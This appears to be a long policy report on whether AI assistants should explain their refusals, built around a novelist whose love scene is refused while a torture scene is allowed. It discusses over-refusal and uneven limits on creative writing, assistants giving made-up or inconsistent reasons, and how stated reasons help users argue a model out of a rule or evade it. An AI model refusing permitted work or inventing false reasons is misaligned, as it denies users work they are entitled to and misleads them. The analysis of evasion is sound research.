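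A developer therefore can't tell from user satisfaction whether its assistant is giving true reasons. A well-phrased false reason could satisfy users just as well, and a developer that adjusted its refusals only to raise satisfaction would have no incentive to prefer the true one.

### Four different benefits

Explaining a refusal could "work" in several ways. The novelist might be less annoyed, trust the assistant more, stop thinking that the line is arbitrary, or get better at guessing what the assistant will decline next. The table shows what the two largest experiments on explained refusals found about each effect.

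| Possible benefit | Who measured it | What a reason changed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the refusal | Zheng and colleagues; Nahar and colleagues | Higher, but with no clear gain when refusals were frequent |
| Trust in the assistant | Nahar and colleagues, as part of an overall rating | No detectable change in the overall rating |
| Perceived arbitrariness | Neither | Unknown |
| Ability to predict the next refusal | Neither | Unknown |

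A novelist's rating of a refusal, opinion of the rule behind it, and knowledge of what the rule forbids can vary independently. The novelist could find a refusal polite and well explained, rate it fairly well, and still think the rule makes no sense. They could also be furious about the rule but know exactly what it forbids, and so stop wasting time on requests that are bound to fail. For a working writer, knowing this may be more useful than a pleasant refusal.

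Some questions in these studies come close to the missing measures. Zheng and colleagues measured transparency by asking whether the chatbot seemed open about how it decided what to share. A company can be entirely open about an arbitrary rule, so a high score wouldn't show that the rule seemed reasonable. Zheng and colleagues also asked what the chatbot should have done with each request, which measures people's standards rather than their predictions of what it would do.

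Researchers could fairly easily test whether a reason helps people predict an assistant's responses. They could show people one refusal, with or without a reason, and have them guess how the assistant would respond to several new requests. Each guess would be right or wrong, so a soothing but useless reason wouldn't improve people's scores. It's a little surprising that studies of explained refusals have paid much more attention to how people feel about a reason than to whether they can use it.

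### The missing comparison

None of these studies put people in the novelist's position, where a model allows one kind of difficult material, refuses a comparable kind, and explains the difference. They therefore don't test the central question of whether explaining such a difference makes it seem less arbitrary.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to this question, though they were studying something else. Each of their chatbots granted one request and refused or evaded another in the same broad category. For half the participants, the chatbot helped with the innocent request but not the malicious one. For the other half, it did the reverse, so a participant might get help with a plan to stir up hostility and then be refused jokes for a coffee-table book.

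People in that second half had good reason to think the chatbot's decisions were perverse. Everyone whose innocent request was refused was in that half, so the low satisfaction of innocent users may partly reflect the inconsistency between the two decisions. The experiment can't separate this effect from ordinary disappointment. The chatbot's reasons dealt only with the request it had refused, not with why it treated the two requests differently. Those requests also differed in an imagined motive, whereas the novelist's two scenes differ in content.

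If the novelist resembles the participants in these experiments, a short reason would probably make the refusal of the love scene less irritating, by less than one point on a seven-point scale. The effect would probably be smaller on the tenth refusal than on the first. A reason that sounded like a moral judgement on consensual sex might well do harm.

Experiments have not yet settled whether a contrastive explanation would work better than an ordinary rationale. It answers the question the novelist asked, and the low ratings for replies that don't match people's expectations give some reason to think this matters. But an explanation that mentions the torture scene also draws attention to the unevenness, and a user who hadn't noticed it might think less of the rule. That risk is small with the novelist, who had already brought it up.

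## Whether giving reasons makes a rule legitimate

A reason may make a refusal less irritating, but a developer might also believe that explaining a rule makes it legitimate. This could be a prediction that people accept a rule more readily when they know the reason for it. It could also be a moral claim that a company owes its reasons to the people its rules affect, whether or not they like those reasons.

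The prediction is about perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a rule-maker has the right to set a rule for them, while the moral claim is about legitimacy itself, which is that right. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, untrue reasons raised satisfaction, but they can't give anyone a right to make rules. A novelist who learned that a company restricts explicit sex to avoid bad publicity might respect the company less and still have been entitled to know the reason.

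### Why people accept rules

The best-known account of why people accept rules is *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) by the American psychologist Tom Tyler, which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about the police and the courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to obey the law. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether the procedure seemed fair than on whether they got what they wanted. In this theory of procedural justice, people judge a procedure by whether they can tell their side and whether the decision-maker seems neutral and well-meaning and treats them with respect.

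Giving a reason mostly helps with neutrality, because people can check that the decision wasn't arbitrary. An assistant can easily be respectful too, but it can't give the novelist much of a say. Since OpenAI doesn't let users argue the assistant out of its rule, the novelist's case has no effect unless someone at the company reads it.

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) reports three experiments on whether people thought algorithmic decisions were just. People seemed to apply much the same standards to them as to human decisions. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, differences between the situations hid any effect it had. A novelist using an AI assistant sees only one style, so whether a refusal seems just may depend more on what the assistant refused than on how it explained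 the refusal.

### Explained removals on Reddit

The largest studies of explained decisions online come from Reddit, a discussion site where volunteer moderators remove posts that break their community's rules and explain only some of the removals. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have a later post removed.

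With so many posts, chance is an unlikely cause. But the study was observational, and moderators had chosen which removals to explain. Suppose they explain a removal to a newcomer who forgot to tag a post, but delete a troll's abuse without comment. The newcomer would probably break fewer rules afterwards than the troll, even without reading the explanation. A statistical model can adjust for differences that researchers have measured, but not for a moderator's hunch about who is worth explaining a removal to.

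Removal alone may also change behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating community, broke fewer rules after moderators removed one of their comments. Only improvement beyond that can be attributed to an explanation.

The explanations that Jhaver and colleagues studied often taught users the community's norms, so they may have worked by telling people what the rule was, not why it existed. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports an experiment on Reddit which suggests that stating the rule can be enough. Some users were shown the relevant rules while they were writing, and Reddit's automatic filter removed 35% fewer of their posts, although some users may only have learned to word their posts to get past the filter.

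*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), a companion survey, directly asked 907 Reddit users about fairness a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation, or had read the community's guidelines, were more likely to think the removal fair and to expect to post again. Of these findings, this is the closest to perceived legitimacy, but people who read guidelines may already be better disposed towards moderators.

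*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator, which seems to count against the view that people need to feel a person has heard them. However, bots and human moderators dealt with different problems. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned account issues, compared with 15% of those that moderators posted from personal accounts.

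Zhou and colleagues also found that elaborate explanations, which helped in routine cases, could backfire when the violation was serious. That result is tentative, since only 33 of the 480 patterns they tested remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Only about 1% of the explanations concerned harmful or illegal content, so the large Reddit dataset mostly shows how people respond to being told about an account problem or a badly formatted post.

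On Reddit, onlookers can also see the explanation for why someone else's post was removed. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), which drew on 85.5 million posts, found that seeing these explanations changed how people behaved. Only the novelist sees the assistant's reply, so a developer that wants other writers to learn from its reasons has to publish them.

None of this shows that users came to think a rule was right. A person can stop breaking a rule because they agree with it, because they now understand what it forbids, or because they are tired of having posts removed.

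### What a developer owes the people it refuses

The moral claim doesn't depend on any of these results. One can set it out as an argument:

1. The developer's rules govern what a very large number of people can write with its assistant.
2. Those people did not choose the rules and can't vote to change them.
3. Anyone who sets rules for that many people without giving them a say owes them a fair chance to contest the rules or leave.
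4. People need to know the reason for a rule in order to contest it or to decide sensibly whether to leave.

If all four are true, the developer owes its users the reasons for its rules.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the European Union use ChatGPT's search function, and they are only some of its users there. Users didn't choose the rules, although they accepted the terms of service and some gave OpenAI feedback on the Model Spec.

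People need to know the reason for a rule to contest it. If the novelist hears only that explicit sex is off limits, they can only say that they disagree. If they hear that the company can't confirm users' ages, the novelist can offer proof of age or point out that the torture scene raises the same problem.

Leaving seems to require less explanation, since knowing which category of content is refused is enough to send the novelist to another assistant. But if they also knew the reason, they could judge whether switching is likely to help. A rule that exists because of the law will probably apply at the next company too, while a rule based on one company's taste may not.

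Sceptics will object most to the idea that a company has a duty to give reasons. A state can fine or imprison people for what they write, but a company that declines to write a love scene only withholds its help, and the novelist can still write the scene alone. A human ghostwriter may turn down erotica without saying why, and few people would demand a reason. The novelist can also use a rival assistant, or download a model and run it under their own rules.

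This objection defeats any claim that developers owe users what a court owes a defendant. It is less convincing as a defence of giving no reasons at all. A ghostwriter turns down one client, while a developer makes the same decision for everyone who asks. Switching to a rival helps users only if its rules differ, and Yu and colleagues found the same pattern of extra warnings in all six models they tested. Switching is also inconvenient for someone who has spent months working on a book with one assistant.

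Legal practice suggests that a developer should give the public a reason for its rule and give a novelist an honest answer when asked, but needn't justify itself in every refusal. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an American judge can generally decide whether to grant a hearing with little or no explanation, but must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. An administrative agency that adopts a new policy must explain the change publicly. Refusing one scene is more like deciding whether to grant a hearing, while the rule behind the refusal is more like the agency's policy.

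### What a reason commits its giver to

Giving a reason has consequences beyond the conversation in which it appears. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer analysed these consequences in his article *Giving Reasons* (1995). His central observation, quoted in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), is that a person who gives a reason for a decision typically provides a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself".

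In his later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, Schauer gives the example of a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain, which implies that he will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. If the man says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend may well ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can refuse, perhaps because he has run out of money, but he now has to explain the difference. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people will rely on it. The commitment is presumptive, so a good enough opposing reason can override it.

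Suppose the assistant tells the novelist that it declined the love scene because explicit content is harmful. The novelist will ask why the torture scene isn't harmful too. The company could restrict torture as well, allow both scenes, or look for a narrower kind of harm. If the company narrows the reason until it covers only explicit sex, the company has merely restated the rule.

The novelist's complaint would be much weaker if the company gave no reason. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, argues that the maxim about treating like cases alike is nearly empty until someone says what makes cases alike. If the company gave no reason, the novelist could say that both scenes are disturbing, and the company could reply that sex and violence are different. But once the company cites harm, it has supplied the standard of comparison, and the two scenes are alike if they do similar harm.

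The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* observes that institutions often treat inconsistency with an earlier decision as an objection to a new one, while individuals tend to look at the question in front of them and may decide they were wrong before. A novelist who turned down one commission and accepted a similar one, for example, might have changed their mind. The assistant may talk like an individual, but the company applies a policy to millions of people, so users can reasonably expect the consistency of an institution.

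### Discipline and silence

This commitment can discipline a rule-maker. Judges say a judgment "will not write" when they can't find adequate legal support for the result they want. A policy team that had to write down why its assistant declines explicit sex, and gave "harm" as the reason, would soon notice that the same reason applies to the fictional torture the assistant allows. It could then look for a better reason or change the rule before any user complained.

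Giving reasons disciplines a rule-maker only if people hold it to those reasons. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred Black buyers from owning houses. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when a court enforces it. Taken literally, that reason would also have covered many wills, contracts and trespass cases, but Schauer notes that the Court didn't apply it to them. Lawyers call such a decision unprincipled because the court evidently didn't take its own reason very seriously.

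The same commitment tempts a rule-maker to say as little as possible. A court that gives a broad reason partly decides future cases whose facts it can't foresee, so Schauer thinks a court that says little may be prudent rather than lazy. An AI company has even more cause for caution, since its products change quickly and OpenAI revised its Model Spec at least three times between October 2025 and October 2026. A category statement such as "I can't write explicit sexual content" is attractive because it doesn't commit the company to any position on torture.

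Caution can justify giving only a narrow or provisional reason, but it doesn't justify giving no reason. The company could say, "We restrict explicit scenes for now because we can't confirm ages, and we'll review this when we can." It could still change the rule later, as long as it explained the change. The novelist could also hold the company to this statement, which the company may want to avoid.

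An assistant that makes up its own reasons might give one user harm as the reason, another the law and a third good taste, and each could fairly expect the company to act on the reason they were given. The company can't honour commitments that conflict and that it doesn't know about. This is another argument for having people write the reason once, even if the model's own account would be accurate.

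Schauer also complicates the demand for sincerity. He says many judges reach a result partly by intuition and then write an opinion that supports it. The opinion doesn't accurately record how they decided, but it still commits the court to the reasons it gives. A company could likewise admit that it first restricted explicit sex because it feared bad publicity and now keeps the restriction because it can't confirm users' ages. That admission would be honest, and it would commit the company to the newer reason.

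### The European duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to explain certain restrictions. When a service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this statement as a way for users to understand the decision and potentially challenge it.

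The statement must include:

- the type of restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any relevant use of automated tools
- the law or contract term at issue, and why the content violates it
- how the user can challenge the decision

A service must therefore explain why a post falls under a rule, but not why it has the rule. If a website removed the novelist's finished love scene, it could comply by citing its ban on explicit content, identifying the explicit passage and describing the appeals process. In this report's terms, that is a very thorough category statement. The right to appeal might be more useful to the novelist than the explanation.

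Article 17 probably doesn't apply when an assistant declines to generate text. It covers restrictions that a service imposes because of "information provided by the recipient of the service" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), and a love scene that the assistant never wrote isn't information the novelist provided. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) points out that a chatbot's user provides only the prompt and the system generates the rest.

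In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further than most in arguing that ChatGPT is a hosting service, but even they accept that its outputs don't meet the definition. They rely instead on the prompts that ChatGPT stores and on custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up and can share. The novelist could build on this by arguing that the prompt is their own information and that a refusal suspends part of the service. That seems strained, because the prompt stays in the conversation and the novelist can keep using the assistant. The novelist would have a much better case if OpenAI took down a custom GPT they had built for drafting romance.

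So a website would have to explain removing the scene, while an assistant can decline to draft it without explanation. This makes some sense, since a removal takes away something the novelist made. But the difference matters more as people do more of their writing with assistants, because a refusal can then prevent a scene from being written.

ChatGPT's new status in the EU doesn't close this gap. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission hasn't designated the chat function in its own right, although they think OpenAI may have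 to cover it in its risk assessment as a related system. OpenAI must consider fundamental rights in that assessment, so it could conceivably examine how refusals affect freedom of expression, but the novelist still wouldn't be entitled to a reason.

### Reasons written for the model

Anthropic's constitution raises a different problem, because it gives many reasons but addresses them mainly to Claude. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, criticises the document in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) for never mentioning human rights, although the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Shany focuses mostly on surveillance and war, but a longer version written with three colleagues deals more directly with what Anthropic explains and to whom.

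In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues welcome the constitution's openness about values and priorities. But they object to Anthropic's statement that it put precision ahead of accessibility and that some topics may interest human readers less. If the text is hard for the public to follow, they argue, Anthropic should have produced a more suitable version for them. They contrast the constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec, which is primarily for human readers, although it gives no reason for its rule on erotica.

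Human rights law would give users a standard that the company didn't write. A novelist who disputes a reason based on Anthropic's values has to argue from those values, as Anthropic describes them. Mor and colleagues think international human rights law would provide a more widely accepted foundation and a common language across countries. The novelist might still not get the love scene, because the main treaty on civil and political rights lets states restrict expression to protect public morals. But the treaty requires a restriction to be necessary for a recognised aim. A company that adopted the same test would have to state its aim, and the novelist could then ask whether the torture scene threatened that aim too.

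Mor and colleagues also find the constitution's passage on Anthropic's more specific guidelines very brief, with only a few examples of what those guidelines might cover. If the guidelines treat sex and violence differently, the novelist may find neither the rule nor the reason for it in the constitution.

Anthropic's preference for judgement over fixed rules also gives its models more to explain. A human official who applies a broad standard usually gives a longer justification than one who applies a fixed rule, because the official has to show how they weighed competing considerations. Anthropic's approach therefore makes individual explanations more important, but Mor and colleagues warn that explanations from AI systems may be limited and unreliable.

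## What an explanation gives away to people trying to get round the rule

A developer may accept that it owes users a reason but hesitate to give one, because people who want to get round the rule will hear it too. Computer scientists and lawyers have argued about this problem for years in fields such as credit scoring and policing. The danger depends on what the reason reveals and what the rule protects.

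### What a reason can reveal

Explaining a refusal can reveal where the line is. If an assistant says it declined to write a love scene because of the graphic detail, a novelist learns that a milder scene would probably be fine, and someone who wants the most explicit text they can get learns roughly how far they can go.

A reason can also reveal which fact about the request would change the answer. Anyone who reads "We can't confirm users' ages" learns that age matters. An adult can then look for an age check, but a fifteen-year-old can lie about their age.

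Explaining an uneven rule carries a further risk, because the user may be able to turn the stated reason against the assistant. If the assistant says it refused a scene because explicit sex is too disturbing, the user can point to the torture it has just written. The user could not make this argument if the rule restricted both scenes.

The novelist might make this argument in good faith, but someone trying to wear the assistant down might use the same words, and the assistant can't reliably tell them apart. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model shouldn't let users argue it out of a rule or let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules, so the torture scene sets no precedent for the love scene.

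Models don't follow these instructions perfectly, so an appeal to precedent may sometimes work. If they did, revealing a principle would do the developer very little harm. But ignoring users' arguments blocks good ones along with bad ones. A novelist who correctly points out that a thriller is an artistic context may get no further than someone who is lying.

### The gaming argument

The general worry is that people will "game" a rule once they understand it. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) defines gaming as deliberately changing a decision-maker's estimate of some quality of yours without changing the quality itself. Suppose a health programme rewards people for the steps their fitness trackers record. Someone who puts the tracker on their dog is gaming the programme, but someone who takes up running is not, because running really does make them healthier.

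Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to change what the decision-maker sees. People make a change only when acceptance is worth the effort or expense. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school chose pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

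A school that expects parents to buy books to qualify can raise its standard. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and that parents will buy up to 40 more. If it requires 140, a family that started with 100 can reach the standard and a family that started with 99 can't. The school still admits the children it wanted, but the family with 100 books has to buy 40 more to get a place it already deserved. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden.

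AI companies can burden writers in the same way. A developer that expects people to pose as novelists may narrow its exception for artistic work so much that real novelists no longer qualify.

Hiding the rule seems an easier defence, and sometimes it is a sensible one. Bambauer and Zarsky describe American police guidance for spotting drug couriers on motorways, which listed suspicious signs such as a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags in the car and an air freshener. An innocent driver gains almost nothing from knowing this list, while a courier can clean the car and add some keys. Yet American police can't keep such criteria entirely secret, because the Constitution requires them to explain their grounds for suspicion. This requirement allows some gaming so that people can challenge a search.

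### When disclosure helps honest people

Credit scoring is a better example for supporters of disclosure. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, imagine someone who learns that paying debts on time raises a credit score, and starts doing so to get a loan. This person is acting strategically but also becomes a better borrower, so the lender has lost nothing by revealing what it looks for.

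Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies and governments exaggerate the threat of gaming. They say disclosure does harm only under fairly narrow conditions. People must be able to change the feature the decision depends on, and the change must be worth making. If the decision depends on several features, people must be able to change them together. They must also learn something from the disclosure that they hadn't already guessed. And the change must not make them more deserving of the result.

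Giving age as the reason for a refusal meets some of these conditions. A fifteen-year-old can easily claim to be older, and the claim doesn't make them an adult. But the explanation reveals little, because most teenagers know that services restrict sexual material by age, and a service that asks for a date of birth has already revealed the reason.

The rule is weak mainly because the assistant accepts users' claims about their age. A child can type "I'm an adult" as easily as an adult can, so the statement gives the assistant hardly any information. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". If the company relies on a proper age check instead, it can reveal that age matters without doing much to help children get round the rule.

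A reason based on a scene's content is harder to exploit. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and noted that a spammer who removes a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, if someone is told "this scene is too explicit" and removes the explicit detail, they have followed the rule. A novelist may be content with the milder scene, but a person who only wanted the explicit detail gains nothing from it.

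Incomplete reasons can also hurt honest people. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) study explanations that reveal only part of how a decision works, using car insurance as their main example. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation leads a driver to expect a $100 tracking device to cut the premium by $200. If the premium falls by only $50, the driver loses $50 by acting on the explanation. Vo and colleagues show that an insurer can rule out such losses only if its explanation never overstates how much a driver will gain from a beneficial change.

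In the same way, a novelist who heard only about age might hand over a passport to an age-checking company and still be refused. To avoid this, Vo and colleagues recommend naming a particular change and its actual result. The reply "I can write this scene if it fades to black" does that. It helps the novelist but gives almost no help to anyone trying to get round the rule, because it reveals only a permitted option.

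### Policies that contain what they forbid

The text of some rules is itself dangerous. OpenAI defends keeping certain policies confidential on the grounds that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may contain that information. Policy writers may have to list exactly which details of a dangerous process a model should leave out, and the list would show readers which details matter.

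This is a strong argument for keeping parts of a weapons policy private. It doesn't apply to explicit sex between adults, because a precise definition of "explicit" doesn't help anyone hurt people. Even for weapons, it justifies withholding the policy's details, but not its purpose. OpenAI says that not every such policy needs to be confidential, and its sample refusal to explain how to build a bomb cites the harm that instructions could cause.

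Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can also keep their instructions private. OpenAI compares these instructions to a customer-service agent's training manual, which the agent uses to answer questions but doesn't hand to customers. In one example, a shop tells the assistant that it can't authorise refunds and should sound sympathetic when explaining this. The shop lets the assistant share the first instruction but not the second. The publisher of a writing app could likewise mark its reason for restricting explicit scenes as shareable and keep the rest of its instructions private.

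### How far secrecy protects a rule

Supporters of explanation have several replies to the security objection, the simplest being that the rules are already public. OpenAI publishes its rules on erotica on its website, including the exception for artistic contexts and the hint that age matters. An assistant that repeats these in a refusal tells a determined reader nothing new.

But most people who are refused have never read the Model Spec, and an explanation reaches them just when they might want to get round the rule. The reply also covers only what a company has published, and OpenAI says the Spec isn't a complete account of "every internal policy distinction". So the reply works well for a reason taken from the public document, but not for one the model draws from confidential instructions.

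Another reply is that a refusal without an explanation also gives information away. Anyone who sees enough requests granted and refused can work out roughly where the line is, and people can pool what they learn. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. OpenAI concedes that even refusing certain carefully constructed prompts can reveal confidential information.

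Working out a rule from refusals takes effort, and the company may notice someone making many similar requests. The results are also unreliable if the model sometimes answers the same request differently. A stated reason saves people that work. This probably makes little difference to determined evaders, who would work out the rule anyway, but more to casual ones, who would otherwise give up.

The most ambitious reply is that a rule that depends on secrecy is already weak. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can infer them. One of OpenAI's published examples shows a rule that doesn't depend on secrecy. A user asks the model to change his mind about how to vote, and the model gives general arguments but won't tailor them to him. OpenAI explains that if it did, anyone could get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted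 to manipulate. OpenAI can safely publish this explanation because the model doesn't rely on the user's claim about who he is.

Secrecy can even make decisions worse. Ghalme and colleagues measure this with what they call the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people guess the rule − error rate when people know it

In an invented example, a lender misjudges 12% of applicants when it hides its rule and 8% when it reveals it, so hiding the rule adds 4 percentage points to its error rate. In experiments on real loan requests, the researchers found that this increase could be large. Small errors in people's guesses about the rule can have large effects, because many applicants adjust their applications to the wrong standard. The lender then rejects people it would have accepted had they known the rule. People with few acquaintances to learn from can suffer most.

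In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. They assume people can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones. In some of the worst cases, the decision-maker's mistakes grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, γ is 0.9 and the factor is 10. Users of AI assistants may be in a similar position, since companies change their rules without announcing it and people keep doing what worked before.

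The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces mistakes, and Hardt and colleagues allow that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) reports that when a decision-maker chooses partly at random, hiding the random choice helps against a pure adversary, while revealing it helps when people's interests partly match the decision-maker's. A bank and a reliable borrower both want the loan to go ahead, but a developer and someone looking for a working bomb recipe have no such common interest.

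In all of these models, wrongly rejecting an applicant also counts as a mistake. A developer might be willing to turn away some honest thriller writers to keep an explosives recipe from one bomber, but it would have much less reason to turn away honest writers of love scenes to stop one dishonest request.

Companies may also cite the risk of gaming as an excuse. Cofone and Strandburg warn that decision-makers can use it to avoid scrutiny or hide bias. If a company restricted explicit sex mainly to avoid embarrassment, "we can't explain for security reasons" would sound better than the truth. The excuse would be weak here, because the novelist is asking about the rule's purpose, not its exact wording.

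### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. All its figures are invented. Suppose an assistant refuses 10,000 users, of whom 200 mean to get round the rule. Giving a reason raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points, which produces 10 more successes. Each of the other 9,800 users gains one unit of benefit from the reason, perhaps by being a little less annoyed or by wasting less time. Explaining then pays unless an extra success does more harm than this:

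9,800 units ÷ 10 successes = 980 units per success

The next table changes the assumptions.

| Invented case | Extra successes | Total gain to other users | Break-even harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 9,800 | 980 |
| The reason raises success by 10 points | 20 | 9,800 | 490 |
| 2,000 users mean to get round the rule | 100 | 8,000 | 80 |
| Other users gain only 0.1 units each | 10 | 980 | 98 |
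| 2,000 such users, and a gain of 0.1 units | 100 | 800 | 8 |

The calculation leaves out people who copy a successful user's method. If each of the 10 successful users shared their method with 20 others who also succeeded, there would be 210 extra successes instead of 10, and the break-even harm would fall from 980 units to about 47.

### Erotica and weapon instructions

For explicit scenes between invented adults, a typical success gives an adult a lawful piece of writing. It is hard to see how that could do 980 times as much harm as a reason does good, or even 47 times as much. Some successes would be worse, such as those where the user is a child. Suppose one extra success in ten went to a child and the rest did no harm. Explaining would still do more good than harm unless each success by a child did more than 9,800 times as much harm as a reason does good. Someone who believes that explicit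 writing seriously damages children might think it does, although the child could probably find similar material elsewhere.

Now suppose the novelist wants the villain to recite working instructions for a bomb. If even one person gets round the rule, that could contribute to several deaths, which outweigh making 980 users slightly less irritated. The other figures probably weaken the case for explaining too, because a larger share of the people asking may have bad intentions, and honest writers gain little from a reason they could have guessed. The last row of the table may therefore be closer to the truth than the first.

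The assistant can still give a reason when it refuses. Saying "Working instructions could hurt real people" gives a would-be bomber no information, so it should produce almost no extra successes. Explaining which missing details would make the instructions work could produce many. The developer should therefore do the calculation separately for each level of detail. For weapons, the calculation would probably favour giving the general reason and withholding the exact line.

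Nobody has measured most of these inputs. There is no published figure for the share of refused fiction writers who mean to get round a rule, and repeated requests are not a reliable sign of it, because a user who asks again may just think the assistant misunderstood. Nor has anyone measured how much a truthful reason helps people who are trying to evade a rule succeed. Experiments have measured part of the benefit to other users and found a modest rise in satisfaction, but there is no common unit for comparing that with the harm done when someone gets round the rule.

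These gaps matter more for sexual fiction that might portray a real person than for the love scene or the bomb, where even large errors in the figures would probably not change the answer. With that kind of fiction, a person who got round the rule could badly hurt someone, but many of the people refused would be honest writers who could use the reason for the refusal.

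## Wording the explanation and testing it

A developer can probably give the novelist a reason for refusing the love scene without serious downsides, but it still has to choose the words. Depending on the wording, the same reason can leave the novelist feeling informed or scolded.

### How a reason becomes a reproach

In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a user wants a very graphic scene in which a client pays a plumber with oral sex. OpenAI accepts the reply "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content," followed by an offer to fade to black. It rejects "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" because the tone might seem judgmental. Neither reply gives a reason, but "can't" describes a limit on the assistant, while "won't engage" sounds like personal distaste. The rejected reply also leaves out the useful fact that the scene was too explicit.

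The other example is a request for racist jokes. In the accepted reply, the assistant declines, adds "I don't write content that insults people based on race or ethnicity," and offers different jokes. In the rejected one, it says that it can't "in good conscience" condone racism, tells the user to treat everyone with kindness, and suggests celebrating diversity instead. Both replies make the same moral objection, but the accepted one spends a single sentence on what the jokes do to people, while the rejected one focuses on the assistant's conscience and how the user should behave.

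A reply can also be a reproach without mentioning morality. For example, "Let's keep your story tasteful" implies that the novelist's chapter is in bad taste.

OpenAI also tells the model not to comment on itself or mention who trained it when it refuses. But in OpenAI's example of a user asking why the assistant won't help write erotica, the approved answer mentions OpenAI's policies. The two are consistent if the assistant leaves the company out of the first refusal and names it when asked. These examples may have been removed in the October 2026 cuts to the style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition adds a default on following relevant social norms, which may partly overlap with the earlier guidance.

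### How models word their refusals now

Li and colleagues, who collected 3,200 replies to harmful requests, built a taxonomy of refusals from research on how people say no to each other. It has three layers:

- **Action:** whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all, judged by what it did and not by what it said it was doing.
- **Rationale:** whether a refusal cited ethics, policy or inability, or gave no reason.
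- **Wording:** whether the refusal was explicit or implied, and which of eleven other features it had, such as an apology, a hedge or an alternative.

The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit and none were hedged. In 55% of refusals the models offered to help with something else, and in 39% they supplied an alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, compared with 4% or fewer for those from early 2026.

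The finding that 70% of refusals cited ethics may overstate how often models lecture. The researchers' examples of an ethical rationale include "I can't help with content that humiliates or degrades someone," which is very close to the reply OpenAI accepts for racist jokes. Three of the wording features are better signs of a lecture: calling the request wrong, stating a general moral principle, and recommending a morally better activity. The reply OpenAI rejects for racist jokes seems to have all three. Even when the request concerned suicide or self-harm, where the user may already feel ashamed, models called it wrong in about 40% of refusals.

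A developer could use these features, with some caution, to look for lectures in its own assistant's replies. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the replies in their study, and on a sample of 77 refusals it agreed with human labels 94% of the time about the rationale but only 81% of the time about morally better suggestions. They also analysed reasons only in complete refusals. If the assistant wrote the novelist a love scene that faded to black, that might count as partial compliance, and its explanation would not be counted.

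### Replies for three kinds of limit

How much the assistant should say depends on the limit. The table gives suggested replies for three cases, assuming the stated reason is the developer's actual reason and the developer has checked it with something like the edit test.

| Limit | First refusal | If the novelist asks why | When to stop arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
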